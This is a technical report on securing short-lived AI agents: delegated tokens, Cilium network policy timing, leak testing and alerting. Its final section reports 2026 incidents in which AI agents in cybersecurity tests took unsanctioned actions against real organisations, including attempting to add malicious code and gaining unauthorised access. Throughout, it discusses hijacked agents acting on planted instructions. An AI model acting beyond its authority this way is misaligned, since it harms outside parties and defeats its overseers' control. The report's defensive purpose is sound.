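*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends reusing existing standards for agents in general. Each agent should have exactly one workload identifier and short-lived credentials, which its language model must not be able to read. The IETF group on workload identity has adopted this proposal and replaced it with its own draft. At its July meeting, the group also aimed to finish a separate draft on workload credentials before the next meeting, in San Francisco.

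Delegation between agents is much less settled. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher, who co-wrote the Transaction Tokens draft, counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation. Fletcher argued that agents need a more capable mechanism than a subject and an actor.

Several individual proposals identify what is missing. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications don't define one consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) finds no common rules for extending and checking a chain of actors, and offers six ways to do it. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that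 existing mechanisms don't adequately limit rights that agents pass on repeatedly, especially between organisations.

The proposals can also give the same field different meanings. In ordinary token exchange, the outer "act" field changes with each handover to name the current agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) instead keeps the "act" field unchanged from the start of the transaction and updates a separate field. A company that mixed the two could apply its rules to the wrong agent. For now, it makes sense to use ordinary token exchange with a strict local policy, kept in one server so that the policy is easy to replace.

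### Tokens that an agent can narrow itself

With all these methods, someone must contact the issuer for each child. Macaroons and Biscuit are token designs that let the parent add restrictions without contacting the issuer. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that uses macaroons for agents and selects each token's scope by matching it to the task. If the scope is poorly chosen, the child may get more access than it needs, but it can't get more than its parent has.

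A macaroon uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. The issuer keeps a secret key K and creates the first code from the token's number. The assistant then adds two conditions:

- code 0 = HMAC(K, token number)
- code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "repository, read only")
- code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "caller is code-repair/searcher/9b2f")

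The searcher receives the token number, both conditions and code 2, but not code 1. The gateway has K, so it can recalculate the whole chain and compare the result with code 2. To remove the second condition, the searcher would need code 1, which it can't work out from code 2. It can still add a third condition before giving the token to another agent.

Any service that checks a macaroon on its own needs the secret key K, and a service that has K can create tokens with any rights. Biscuit avoids this by using digital signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which contains a fresh public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To add a condition, the holder signs a new block with that private key, includes another fresh public key, and passes on only the newest private key. A service can check the chain of blocks with the issuer's public key, which can't be used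 to create tokens.

| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the rights | authorisation server | parent | parent |
| What binds a restriction to the token | server's signature on a new token | chain of HMAC codes | chain of signatures |
| What a service needs to check it | server's public key, for signed tokens | secret key K | issuer's public key |
| Whether the issuer learns of each child | yes | no | no |

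The issuer doesn't know which children exist, so it can't list their tokens or cancel one by name. Cancelling the original token number stops every token made from it, if each service checks a list of cancelled numbers. A single child's token can be cancelled if it includes a condition with the child's name. Biscuit also gives each block its own identifier, so a company can cancel one branch once it finds the identifier in a log.

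The issuer also checks the parent's group only when it creates the first token. If the company later removes a right from the group, existing tokens keep that right until they expire. The issuer does not check what the child's own group may do, so the gateway would still have to take the child's name from its certificate and apply that group's rules, as it does without these tokens.

The condition that names the caller is essential, because without it the token is a bearer token that many children could share. The code-repair company would gain little from either design, because it already has a gateway that checks groups and an issuer that could easily handle 1,200 requests an hour. Both designs are more useful when children run where they can't reach the issuer.

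### How many children, and for how long

Intersection limits what each child can do, but a parent can still start too many children. A hijacked reader that starts 1,000 searchers could overload the repository or run up a large model bill, even if every searcher stayed within its rights.

A limit on how many agents each agent can create isn't enough if the new agents can create more. If each agent can create three others, the first agent can have 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 descendants over four generations. If each can create five, the total over five generations is 3,905. A company that allows several generations should therefore limit the total number of descendants.

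The code-repair service could use these limits:

- **Depth:** readers may start searchers, and searchers may start nothing.
- **Number:** each reader may start four searchers in its lifetime. A limit on searchers running at once would let a reader keep replacing those that finished.
- **Total:** the searchers' namespace holds at most 150 pods, which Kubernetes can enforce with a quota. At least 38 readers would have to use their full allowance to fill it.
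- **Lifetime:** a searcher's credentials expire no later than its parent's. A reader in its seventh minute can give a searcher three minutes at most.

The starter program should enforce the first two limits because it knows which agent asked for which child. Readers should not have permission to create pods themselves, because they could then bypass both the count and the admission rules that keep agents in the right group.

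The starter also has to handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, if a reader with three searchers sends two requests at once, the starter might check both against a count of three and allow both. Zhou and Zhang note a similar condition for Bounded Agents, a system that tracks each session's history, scope and budget. Its guarantee holds only if it makes admission decisions one at a time.

### Shutting off a whole family

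Zhou and Zhang point out that a child agent may continue working after its parent has changed plans. It may also continue after the company has revoked the parent's name. If the company finds a hijacked reader, it should assume that the reader's searchers have received bad instructions too.

To make it quick to find an agent and all its descendants, the starter can put the same family number in each of their tokens. The number in a transaction token would work, since a replacement token can't change it. With ordinary token exchange, the family number needs its own top-level field in the token, because services must ignore the earlier actors listed in nested fields.

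The company should then act in this order:

1. Tell the starter to refuse new agents for that family.
2. Add the family number to the gateway's revoked list, so one entry blocks every member's calls.
3. Close the family's open connections and delete its pods.
4. Cancel any credentials the agents obtained from outside services, or wait for them to expire.

If the company deleted the pods first, a surviving member could start replacements in the meantime.

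A family number works poorly when two parents share a child, because shutting off one family also interrupts work for the other. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, which keeps a graph of who delegated to whom and removes only the affected link. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid path leads to it. The code-repair company does not need the graph because each searcher has only one parent.

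## Keeping rules correct while agents start and stop

A group rule can stay the same for months, but it has to be applied to every new agent. When the starter program creates a reader, the machines that host the reader, the repository and the ticket database must all receive the information that this pod is a reader. They receive it at different times, and until the last one has it, the agent may have access it shouldn't have or lack access it needs.

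Incorrect rules during the first half-minute hardly matter for an ordinary server because it runs for so long. For an agent that runs for ten minutes, half a minute is 5% of its runtime, and the code-repair service starts a new agent every three seconds.

### One reader from start to clean-up

*Inside Cilium CNI* (Sleijster, 2026) describes how Cilium connects a new pod at the payments company Adyen. Cilium gives the pod an address, creates a virtual cable between the pod and its machine, and sets the pod's routes. It then registers the pod, finds or creates the identity number for the pod's labels, works out which rules apply, loads them into the kernel, and reports success to Kubernetes. The agent's software starts only after that report, so the pod's own machine should already be enforcing the rules by then.

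The table places these steps in the life of reader 5e1c. The times are invented for illustration, since real ones vary with the cluster.

| Time | Event | Access that may be wrongly open | Access that may be wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The starter creates the pod | none | none |
| 1 s | The pod gets an address | Other machines may still link the address to a publisher that held it before | Other machines may link it to an agent with fewer rights |
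| 2 s | Cilium looks up the readers' identity number | If Cilium can't read the pod's labels, no group rule applies | In stricter settings, everything |
| 3 s | The reader's machine loads the rules | Some other network plugins start the software before this step | Blocking rules may load before the rules that allow connections |
| 4 s | The agent's software starts | none new | The ticket database's machine may not know the new address yet |
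| 4–14 s | The certificate arrives | none | Services that check certificates refuse the reader |
| 15 s | The reader opens ticket 745 | none new | Any of the delays above, if it lasts this long |
| 10 min | The starter deletes the pod | The agent can keep working while it shuts down | none |
| Afterwards | The address returns to the pool | The next holder may get a reader's access | The next holder may lack its own |

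The model takes a few seconds to choose its first tool, and most of the early gaps close in that time. But other software in the pod, such as a fixer's start-up script or a library that it loads, can open a connection in the first second.

When shutting down an agent, Kubernetes asks its pod to stop and by default waits up to 30 seconds before killing the processes. A hijacked agent can ignore the request and keep acting during that time. The readers have nothing to save, so the company can cut the wait to a second or two. It should also have the gateway refuse the agent's name before it deletes the pod, which also blocks requests made with leftover credentials.

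### Pods that start before their rules

According to the Kubernetes documentation, a network plugin may take some time to process a new policy, and a pod created in the meantime may start without protection. Once the plugin has processed the policy, it must isolate every later pod before any of its software runs. The rules that allow connections may take effect after the isolation, so a new pod may briefly have no network access. It may also reach a service on one machine immediately but a service on another only a few seconds later.

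The code-repair company's policies are permanent, so its agents can start unprotected only if the company has just added or changed a policy. If it wrote a separate policy for each agent, it would risk a pod starting before its policy took effect 1,200 times an hour. For a new agent type, the company should create the policies well before it starts the first agent. Kubernetes provides no way to check whether the plugin has finished applying a policy, so the company has to test this by trying a connection that the policy should block.

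These guarantees hold only for plugins that follow the Kubernetes rules in full. In its standard mode, Amazon's plugin sets up policies while the pod is starting, and AWS's *Restrict Pod network traffic with Kubernetes network policies* says that new pods can send and receive anything until this is done. In a 2024 GitHub discussion, a contributor said the gap lasts for the first one or two seconds. If 1,200 agents start each hour, they have a combined 20 to 40 minutes of unrestricted access per hour, even though the policies never change.

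According to the same contributor, once the plugin begins enforcing rules, it ends any connection opened during the gap. This limits the damage but can't recover data that has already left. Ending these connections can also break permitted calls. In another GitHub (2024) thread, a pod sent a request before enforcement began, and the plugin then dropped the reply. An agent might mistake that for a fault in the service and look for another way to get its answer.

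Cilium loads the rules before the software starts, but a pod can still start without the right ones if Cilium can't read its labels, for instance because it has lost contact with the Kubernetes API server. Cilium then gives the pod a temporary identity called "init". According to Cilium's *Endpoint Lifecycle*, in the "default" mode a pod with this identity can connect to anything unless some policy selects "init" pods. The company's default-deny policies don't help, because they select pods by namespace and Cilium doesn't yet know this pod's namespace. In the "always" mode, Cilium drops the traffic instead.

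This should be rare, since Kubernetes needs the API server to start pods, but it is easy to prevent. One cluster-wide policy that selects "init" pods and allows only name lookups would block all their other traffic.

### Connections that are already open

Suppose that, while 100 readers are running, the company removes the rule that lets them reach the repository directly. New connections will fail as soon as the change arrives. Existing connections may stay open or close, depending on the plugin, because Kubernetes doesn't define what should happen to them. The same is true when a pod's labels change. Kubernetes recommends avoiding changes that might affect existing connections.

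Short agent lifetimes make this easier. Ten minutes after a rule changes, every agent that started under the old rule has stopped and its connections have closed, so the company can wait if the change is routine. If it removes the rule because of an attack, it should delete the affected pods and start new ones instead of relying on the plugin to cut their connections.

When the company moves a service rather than restricting one, it should add the new rule, wait ten minutes, and then remove the old one, so that agents never lose access in the middle of a task.

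### Old addresses and old lookups

Sun and Kohavi disconnected one machine's Cilium program from the API server, then restarted pods until one received a used address, so that the new pod would be treated as the address's previous holder. That machine then accepted a call that its policy prohibited.

The researchers had to work to produce that result, but they also list more ordinary causes, such as an upgrade that takes the Cilium program down or an API server too busy to send updates. They advise checking certificates as well as network rules, which the gateway in the code-repair service already does. A reader that gets a publisher's old address may be able to open a connection meant for publishers, but its certificate still identifies it as a reader.

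Each machine also keeps a table of open connections so replies can pass without a fresh check. A new pod could inherit entries that belonged to the previous holder of its address. To prevent this, Cilium searches the whole table for the address whenever it creates or deletes a pod, and removes any matching entries.

At Adyen, this precaution stopped pods from starting. Sleijster reports that some machines had about 7 million entries in the table, most of them expired, and that Cilium could search about 200,000 a second. Each search therefore took 35 seconds, and a full table of 16 million would have taken 80 seconds. Only one search can run at a time, so when 50 pods started together, those at the back of the queue passed the 90-second limit. Kubernetes then retried them, which lengthened the queue.

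The expired entries had piled up because Cilium cleans the table less often when it finds little to remove, and the interval between cleanings had grown to as much as 12 hours. Adyen set a fixed interval of 60 seconds and has not seen the error since.

Short-lived agents would run into this problem sooner. If two machines share the 1,200 agents, each machine handles ten starts and ten stops a minute, which require 20 searches. Each search can take at most three seconds, so a machine would fall behind at about 600,000 entries, a small fraction of what Adyen had. The agents make few connections, and Cilium removes their entries when they stop. But a busy long-running program on the same machine could still fill the table, so the company should copy Adyen's setting or run such programs on other machines.

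Cilium relies on watching DNS lookups to apply rules based on site names. Agent Sandbox notes that even a permitted download fails without the policy that enables this. A program that cached a lookup from before the policy applied would also be blocked until it looked the name up again.

The opposite error occurs when a site moves and a stranger receives its old cloud address. Agents may connect to the stranger while the rule still contains that address, although software that checks the site's certificate will normally detect the mismatch. An agent's own lookups can't be more than ten minutes old, but a sandbox that has been idle for three hours may hold a three-hour-old result, so it should look up every name again when it receives a task. Sending outside requests through a proxy removes most of the problem, because then only the proxy needs to look up outside sites.

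### Labels that create too many identities

With group labels, the ticket database's machine needs only the readers' shared identity number in its list of allowed senders, however many readers start.

If each pod also has a label with the agent's own name, and Cilium uses that label when assigning numbers, every reader gets its own number. The policy's text doesn't change, and it still admits all readers. But the list behind it must gain an entry whenever a reader starts and lose one whenever a reader stops, as if the company had written a separate rule for each agent.

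If Cilium keeps an unused number for 15 minutes, each number exists for 25 minutes in all:

*1,200 agents an hour × 25/60 hours = 500 numbers at once*

| Labels that count towards identity | New identities | Identities at once | Readers' entries at the ticket database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent type | none after the first start | 3 | 1 |
| Agent type and software version | 3 with each new version | 6 during an update | 2 during an update |
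| Agent type and agent name | 1,200 an hour | 500 | 250 |

The 15-minute figure may be too low. A private cluster's configuration on alexlebens.dev combines a 15-minute clean-up interval with a 30-minute timeout for unused identities. With a wait of at least 30 minutes, 800 or more identities would exist at once.

Either figure is far below the limit on identities. Cilium's *Security Identities* lists 65,280 for pods in one cluster, numbered 256 to 65,535. If each agent uses one for 25 minutes, the service would have to start about 157,000 agents an hour to use them all. It would reach another limit first, because each pod's rule list holds about 16,000 entries by default, according to Cilium's *Scalability report*. The repository admits all three types, so its list would fill at roughly 39,000 agents an hour. The company can raise this limit. It can also have Cilium block all of a pod's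 traffic if the list overflows, which is safe but would make the repository unreachable for everyone.

Clusters have reached this ceiling in practice. Google engineer dordel (2023), in *CFP*, a design proposal for Cilium, lists clusters that reached 65,000 identities and rule lists that overflowed among the reasons for a redesign. Duplicate identities were one cause. In a test with 5,000 machines that each ran one pod of the same application, changing a label on the namespace produced 4,999 duplicates because every machine created its own identity. Cilium's *Identity Management Mode* describes the resulting feature, still in beta, in which one central program creates the identities. Whether or not it uses this feature, the company should avoid relabelling a namespace while agents are running in it.

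For a service of this size, how often identities change is a bigger concern than how many there are. According to the proposal, every machine recalculates the rules for all its pods whenever Cilium creates or deletes an identity. With per-agent labels, this would happen 2,400 times an hour, or once every 1.5 seconds. The proposal is out of date and newer versions of Cilium may do less work, but group labels avoid the problem either way.

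Cilium's documentation advises operators of large clusters to limit the labels that count toward a pod's identity, and to exclude labels such as timestamps and hashes. Cilium ignores several such labels by default, but it does not seem to ignore the Job name. Kubernetes adds this label to a pod when it runs a task as a "Job". If the starter runs every agent as its own Job, each pod gets a unique label that nobody at the company chose.

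Cilium's sample setting excludes the label "job-name", but recent versions of Kubernetes also add "batch.kubernetes.io/job-name", which would still count because Cilium matches patterns from the start of a label. Listing the labels that should count is safer than excluding those that shouldn't. If the company lists only "type$", Cilium uses the "type" label and a few built-in ones, including the namespace and the service account. The dollar sign prevents matches with longer names. Labels that begin with "app.kubernetes.io" also count automatically, so the starter must not put an agent's name in one of them. The new setting takes effect after the company restarts Cilium.

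### How long a rule takes to arrive

The length of most of these gaps depends on how fast changes travel through the cluster. Published tests give some idea of this speed, but none measures policy delay for short-lived pods that start and stop at a steady, stated rate.

Red Hat (2025) measured the delay directly by adding policies to pods that were already running, trying all 250 connections that each policy allowed, and recording the slowest. Red Hat's bug report *higher latency while applying network policies at scale* describes a test closer to a sudden burst of work, because it created ten namespaces full of pods in parallel. Cilium's report covers a much larger cluster but used Kubernetes 1.18.3, which dates from 2020.

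| Test | Cluster | Pods created | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat, running pods | 24 worker machines, 2,400 pods | none during the measurement | 5.5 s with 412,000 low-level network rules on each machine |
| Red Hat, bug report | 24 worker machines, 2,760 test pods | ten namespaces in parallel, no rate given | some servers reachable within 10 s, others only after 30 s |
| Cilium, 250 new policies | 1,000 worker machines, 50,000 pods | none during the measurement | all machines received the policies in under 5 s; each pod then took under 0.6 s |
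| Cilium, mass deletion | the same | 10,000 deleted and recreated, no rate given | charts only, with no stated delay |

Tests with real turnover measured other things. Istio's *Scaling in the Clouds* changed the size of one service every second, to between 85 and 115 copies, and relabelled a namespace every minute. That turnover is much harsher than the code-repair service's, but the paper reports a comparison of requests handled per processor core. Red Hat (2026) repeatedly deleted and recreated whole namespaces to see whether this disturbed other traffic. Microsoft Azure ran 100,000 pods under 2,000 policies and reported processor and memory use. kube-network-policies' *Testing & Benchmarking* leaves measuring the delay between creating a policy and enforcing it to future work.

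The code-repair service is much smaller than these clusters. It has 200 agents, about a dozen lasting rules and one new pod every three seconds, so a delay of one or two seconds seems more likely than a delay of 30 seconds. This is a guess, so the company should measure the delay on its own cluster, particularly at the busiest hour and during a Cilium upgrade.

### Sandboxes that start before their task

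Starting a pod from nothing can take much longer than loading its rules. Some companies therefore keep a pool of idle sandboxes and give one a task when a request arrives. The agent begins almost at once, but its group may change after the sandbox has started.

With one shared pool, each sandbox might start with the label "type: idle", which the starter later changes to "type: reader". Cilium then finds the new number and rebuilds the sandbox's rules. Meanwhile, the sandbox's status passes through "waiting-for-identity", "waiting-to-regenerate" and "regenerating" before it returns to "ready". The starter should hold back the task until the sandbox has the readers' number and is ready. It should check both because a "ready" status may still date from before the change.

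Even then, only the sandbox's own machine has applied the new label. In dordel's proposed design, the shared record of a relabelled sandbox can keep its old identity until the central program replaces it, and other machines rely on that record. If the old label was "idle" and idle sandboxes have no access, a late update only causes requests to be refused. If the old label was "publisher", the repository's machine may keep treating the sandbox as a publisher after it has become a reader. A sandbox should therefore move only from "idle" to a group, never from one group to another.

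Agent Sandbox's demonstration avoids the problem by creating each sandbox with its team label. The code-repair company can do the same with a separate pool for each agent type. It needs separate pools anyway if its rules select pods by service account, since a pod can't change its account. A reader in the pool then has a reader's network access from the start but no assigned ticket, so the gateway refuses every request it makes for a ticket.

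If a sandbox takes 30 seconds to start, the pools must cover 30 seconds of demand. That means five idle readers, four fixers and one publisher on average, plus some spares for busy moments. At that size, a sandbox waits about 30 seconds for its task. On a quiet night it could wait for hours while its software and lookups become outdated, so the company should replace any sandbox that has been idle for, say, 15 minutes.

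A sandbox should not return to the pool after its task, because it may still contain code, ticket text, package files, saved logins, a running background process or an open connection. A clean-up script removes only what its author thought of, and a hijacked agent may have hidden something. Teleport's *Secure Agent Environment* recommends a time limit on the virtual machine that runs an agent, so that untrusted code exists only as long as it is needed. Teleport sells such environments, but the advice applies to any such environment.

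### Remedies and what they cost at start-up

The most direct remedy is to hold the agent until its rules work. Kubernetes can run a small program, called an init container, before the agent's own software, and network policies apply to both. Kubernetes suggests using one to wait until the pod can reach the services it needs. On its own, this check would also succeed in a pod with no restrictions at all, so the company should add another:

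1. Connect to every destination on the reader's list, and repeat until all of them answer.
2. Connect to a test server that accepts anyone but is on no agent's list. This attempt must fail.
3. Start the agent.

The order matters because a pod whose network isn't up yet would pass the forbidden-connection test simply because it can't connect to anything. The test server has to accept all connections so that only the reader's outbound rules can stop this one. Cilium normally drops forbidden packets without a reply, so the program has to wait for a timeout. One second should be enough inside a cluster. If the forbidden connection succeeds, the program should retry for a few seconds. If it still succeeds, the program should give up and the starter should delete the pod.

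Failing closed means a pod without rules gets no access. Cilium's "always" mode and a policy for "init" pods have this effect, and so does the strict mode of Amazon's plugin. Under strict mode, every pod in the cluster needs rules for everything it connects to, including the name service. One user on GitHub objected that writing these rules could take days on a large cluster. The code-repair company has written them for its own namespaces, so it would have fewer left to write. In an outage, new agents will fail to start properly, which is the right result for a program that reads outsiders' text.

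Because address records can be out of date, the company should wait before reusing an address. Amazon's 30-minute wait is longer than the company needs, because records inside a cluster normally catch up within seconds. A one-minute wait is twice the slowest delay in the Red Hat tests and would keep only 20 more addresses out of use. If the company's plugin can assign the address that has been free the longest, a pool of 256 would allow a wait of nearly three minutes without adding addresses. No practical wait would outlast a long outage like the one Sun and Kohavi staged, so if a machine's Cilium program loses contact with the API server, the company should not start more agents until it recovers.

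| Remedy | Added start-up time | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the agent until both checks pass | one second plus the policy delay | ten more pods alive if the delay reaches 30 s |
| Fail closed | none beyond the wait for allowed connections | rules for every pod; no new agents during an outage |
| Rest each address for one minute | none | 20 addresses |
| Start a new sandbox for each task | the full start, 30 s in this example | ten more pods alive |
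| Take a new sandbox from a pool for its type | almost none | ten idle sandboxes, plus spares |

Failing closed and resting addresses before reuse add so little delay that the company should do both from the beginning. Holding the agent is most useful for fixers, which run downloaded code as soon as they start. With a pool of sandboxes, the checks can run while a sandbox is idle, so even a slow check doesn't delay the task.

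## Testing the limits and reading the logs

The start-up check in the previous section tries only one forbidden connection, to a test server, so a fixer that could also open the ticket database would pass it. No failed task would reveal the gap either, because most of the mistakes Red Hat saw in its own deployments leave every agent working normally. The company needs a test that covers every group and destination, and logs that still identify an agent after it is deleted.

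### Fifteen checks

Three agent types and four destinations make 12 pairs. The rules allow eight and block four. Adding one unlisted outside site for each agent type brings the total to 15 checks.

| Agent type | Model endpoint | Repository | Ticket database | Package registry | Unlisted outside site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | allow | allow | allow | refuse | refuse |
| Fixer | allow | allow | refuse | allow | refuse |
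| Publisher | allow | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The company should start its test agents through the normal starter programs, because different rules may apply to a pod that an engineer creates by hand. If agents reach a destination through a proxy or the gateway, the checks that are expected to succeed should use that route. The checks that are expected to be refused should try both that route and a direct connection, and both attempts should fail. If the company has replaced the public registry with its own mirror, it should test the mirror in the registry's column and can use the public registry as an unlisted site.

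The seven refusals prove little on their own, because a pod with no network connection would pass all seven, and no agent can open a ticket database that is offline. The eight allowed checks rule out these explanations, since at least one type of agent may use each of the four destinations. A fixer's failure to open the ticket database is evidence that the block works only if a reader opened the database at about the same time. No agent may reach the unlisted site, so no allowed check covers it, and the company should confirm from an unrestricted machine that the site is up. The allowed checks also find rules that are too strict, which somebody might otherwise fix in a hurry by giving the agent more access than it needs.

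In a stronger control, the operator in Agent Sandbox's GitHub demonstration adds the missing rule and Sandbox B's download then succeeds, so the rule's absence must have caused the earlier refusal. The project's test script exits with an error if any result is wrong, so a company can set its release process to stop when the script fails. Chandramouli and Butcher list such automated testing as an advantage of identity-based rules, because a company can test them by running the application and tracing its calls.

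These 15 checks cover connections, not what agents do over them. The gateway needs similar pairs of checks. One pair confirms that a reader can open its own ticket, 745, but not ticket 746. Another confirms that a publisher can submit a branch but a reader can't.

### When to run the checks

Each test agent should begin its five checks together as soon as its software starts, when the rules are most likely to be incomplete. A connection that should be allowed may fail briefly while rules arrive, so it passes if it succeeds within, say, 15 seconds. For a connection that should be refused, the agent should keep trying for the whole 15 seconds, and a single success fails the test.

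After a rule change, the company should run the checks on both new agents and those that were already running. One test agent should also open a connection before the change and try to keep using it afterwards, since network plugins differ in whether they cut existing connections. The company should repeat these tests after upgrading the network software or changing the model behind the agents.

A deleted agent can't run checks, so to test access after shutdown, the tester should keep a copy of a test reader's certificate and private key. The gateway should refuse these credentials once the company has revoked the reader's name, even in the seconds while the pod is still shutting down. The tester can then start publishers until one receives the reader's old address, and run the publisher's five checks from there. If that publisher can open the ticket database, the old address still has the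 reader's access.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose 300 test agents start and none makes a forbidden connection. If a fraction *p* of all starts leaked, and the starts were independent, the chance of seeing no leak would be:

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰*

At a leak rate of 1%, this chance is 4.9%. A clean result therefore gives 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, three divided by the number of clean starts closely approximates the exact limit.

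| Clean starts | Upper limit on the leak rate | Leaking agents at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 114 an hour |
| 300 | 1% | 12 an hour |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 an hour |
| 86,400 | 0.0035% | 1 a day |

Even after 300 clean starts, the code-repair service could still have up to 12 leaking agents an hour. The company can get a much lower limit by recording the start-up check of every real agent, since three days of normal operation produce 86,400 starts. But that check covers only one forbidden destination, so the company would still need the 15 checks for the others.

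Independence is harder to achieve than a large sample. If the company starts 300 agents on one machine during a quiet 15 minutes, they all depend on the same copy of the network software in the same condition. The sample should cover every machine, busy and quiet hours, and all three agent types. Publishers make up a tenth of all starts, so a sample of 300 in the usual proportions would include only 30, and the limit for publishers alone would be 9.5%.

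Even a well-chosen sample covers only the conditions and destinations the company tested, so it can't put an upper limit on the leak rate during an outage that didn't occur in testing. It also doesn't measure how hard a hijacked agent might search for a gap, because the test agents try a fixed list of destinations. Before its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic now asks outside partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. The code-repair company could run a similar exercise before each major change.

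### Tracing a deleted agent

Suppose the company finds a refused connection to files.example in yesterday's network log. The sender was a searcher, one of the helpers that Maria's assistant can start, and it no longer exists. Five records link the refused packet to her request:

| Record | What it contains | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Cilium's flow log | time, pod "searchers/searcher-9b2f", destination, "dropped" | the pod's name |
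| Starter program's record | pod, address, machine, full agent name, parent, family number, start and deletion times | the agent's name and family number |
| Gateway's log | full agent name, family number, tool, object, decision | the agent's tool calls |
| Authorisation server's log | family number, Maria, assistant, searcher, rights granted | the user and the chain of agents |
| Assistant's request log | family number, Maria's words, time | the original request |

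The starter's record links the other logs. Kubernetes discards its description of a pod after deleting it, so the starter must write this record when it creates the agent and store it outside the cluster. The code-repair agents have no user, so the starter should record the ticket instead.

Some firewalls log only an IP address, so the company has to look up which agent held that address at the time. This works only if the firewall's clock matches the clock used to record address assignments. An address can pass from one agent to another within seconds, so if a clock is off by half a minute, the company may blame the next agent to hold the address.

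In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026), who designs identity systems for companies, recommends keeping the person, the agent and the workload separate in every authorisation log. Bhushan also wants each action to be traceable to the delegation that permitted it. If the gateway logged only its own service account, the third record could belong to any agent, and the action could not be traced to its delegation.

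Chandramouli and Butcher likewise require monitoring to cover every user request and every service call it triggers. They also want companies to match changes in their directories with valid requests. For the code-repair service, this means logging changes to labels, registration entries and grants. If a new group gains the right to submit code and nobody can find a request for it, the company should treat the change as a possible attack.

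### Counting refusals and setting an alert

Cilium's monitoring component, Hubble, can count refused connections. In Agent Sandbox's setup, sandbox B's failed download raises a counter with these labels:

- Action: dropped
- Direction: egress
- Source: sandbox-demo/sandbox-team-b
- Destination: github.com

The counters track refused attempts by source and destination. Prometheus, a common system for collecting measurements, reads them at regular intervals. A query can then calculate the rate of refused attempts over the last five minutes for each pair, and an alert rule can use that rate. For alerts to reach people, the company must also connect Prometheus to Alertmanager, the component that sends them.

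This setup needs a change for short-lived agents, because the source label contains the pod's name. With 1,200 agents an hour, the company could get many new counters. It could also miss a forbidden attempt, because Prometheus calculates a rate by comparing successive readings of the same counter. If a reader makes only one such attempt, its counter may first appear with a value of 1 and stay there until the reader is deleted, so the rate is zero and no alert fires.

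A counter for each namespace that omits the pod and destination avoids most of this, because the readers' counter continues as individual readers come and go. The company can look up the pod and destination in Hubble's flow logs, which record each attempt separately. Agent Sandbox recommends the flow logs for this purpose and suggests sending them to a central log store.

The threshold depends on how often agents make harmless mistakes. If 2% of the code-repair agents tried one forbidden connection each, the company would see 24 attempts an hour, too many to call someone each time. It could start with these rules and adjust them after a week:

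- Call someone at once if an agent tries to reach the metadata service or another agent.
- Call someone if five agents of one type try the same unlisted site within ten minutes, since they may have read the same planted instruction.
- Put all other refusals in a daily list, sorted by ticket and destination.

The acceptance test can check the alarm as well as the rules. Each of its seven refusals should appear in the flow logs, and a test attempt to reach the metadata service should trigger a call. If any of these is missing, the company has found a fault in its monitoring before it needs the alarm.

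Data that leaves by a permitted route doesn't show up in refusal counts, so the company should also track how much data each agent type sends to its allowed destinations and look into sudden increases.

### Observing traffic before restricting it

Chandramouli and Butcher call their method of writing rules from recorded traffic "observe-and-lock-down". Once the rules are in place, the company uses measurements from a service mesh's proxies to check the rules' effect and correct them. Chandramouli and Butcher add that this work gives an organisation the routine it needs to keep its rules current.

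For agents, the record may include unwanted calls as well as needed ones. Suppose a planted fault report sends three readers to a file-sharing site on the day of the recording. If software automatically turns the record into rules, every later reader will be allowed to use that site, and the acceptance test will list it as an allowed destination and pass.

A minimum number of calls wouldn't solve this, because the PRISM trials showed that frequent use is poor evidence of need. Some faults also require an unusual tool, so rare use doesn't prove an attack.

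It is safer for the company to write its eight group rules first and then compare them with the recorded traffic. If no rule covers a call, the group's owner must give a reason for allowing it, beyond the fact that an agent tried it, before the company adds a rule.

The company can also do this without opening the network. It can apply default deny from the start and use the flow logs, which record refused attempts, to study what the agents tried to reach. The record will be incomplete, because an agent whose first step fails may never attempt the second. Some tasks will fail during the trial, but that is better than risking a leak of the company's code through an open network.

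### Three incidents in 2026

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real outside systems. The tests measured hacking ability, and the organisations had switched off or reduced the usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a code-repair agent would do such things. They are better evidence of how limits on access fail. Bhushan distinguishes a containment failure, in which an agent defeats a security control, from an authority failure, in which it goes outside its task using access it already has.

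AI agents exceeded their authority during a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

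AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and none of them escaped the sandbox. The access was too broad, but a test of the rules would have passed because they allowed the whole internet. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. General security monitoring eventually flagged unusual outbound data, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding detailed network controls to these exercises, requiring a justification for internet access, and introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run.

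Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of old logs from 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic found six runs in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and both Anthropic and its partner believed this was true. A misconfiguration in the partner's test environment had left access open, so the models didn't have to bypass a control to reach the internet.

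The unlisted-site check would find this kind of gap. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped. Reading logs can't replace the test, because only about one run in 23,500 led to unauthorised access. A company could read thousands of logs without learning that a path was open, whereas one connection from inside the environment could reveal it.

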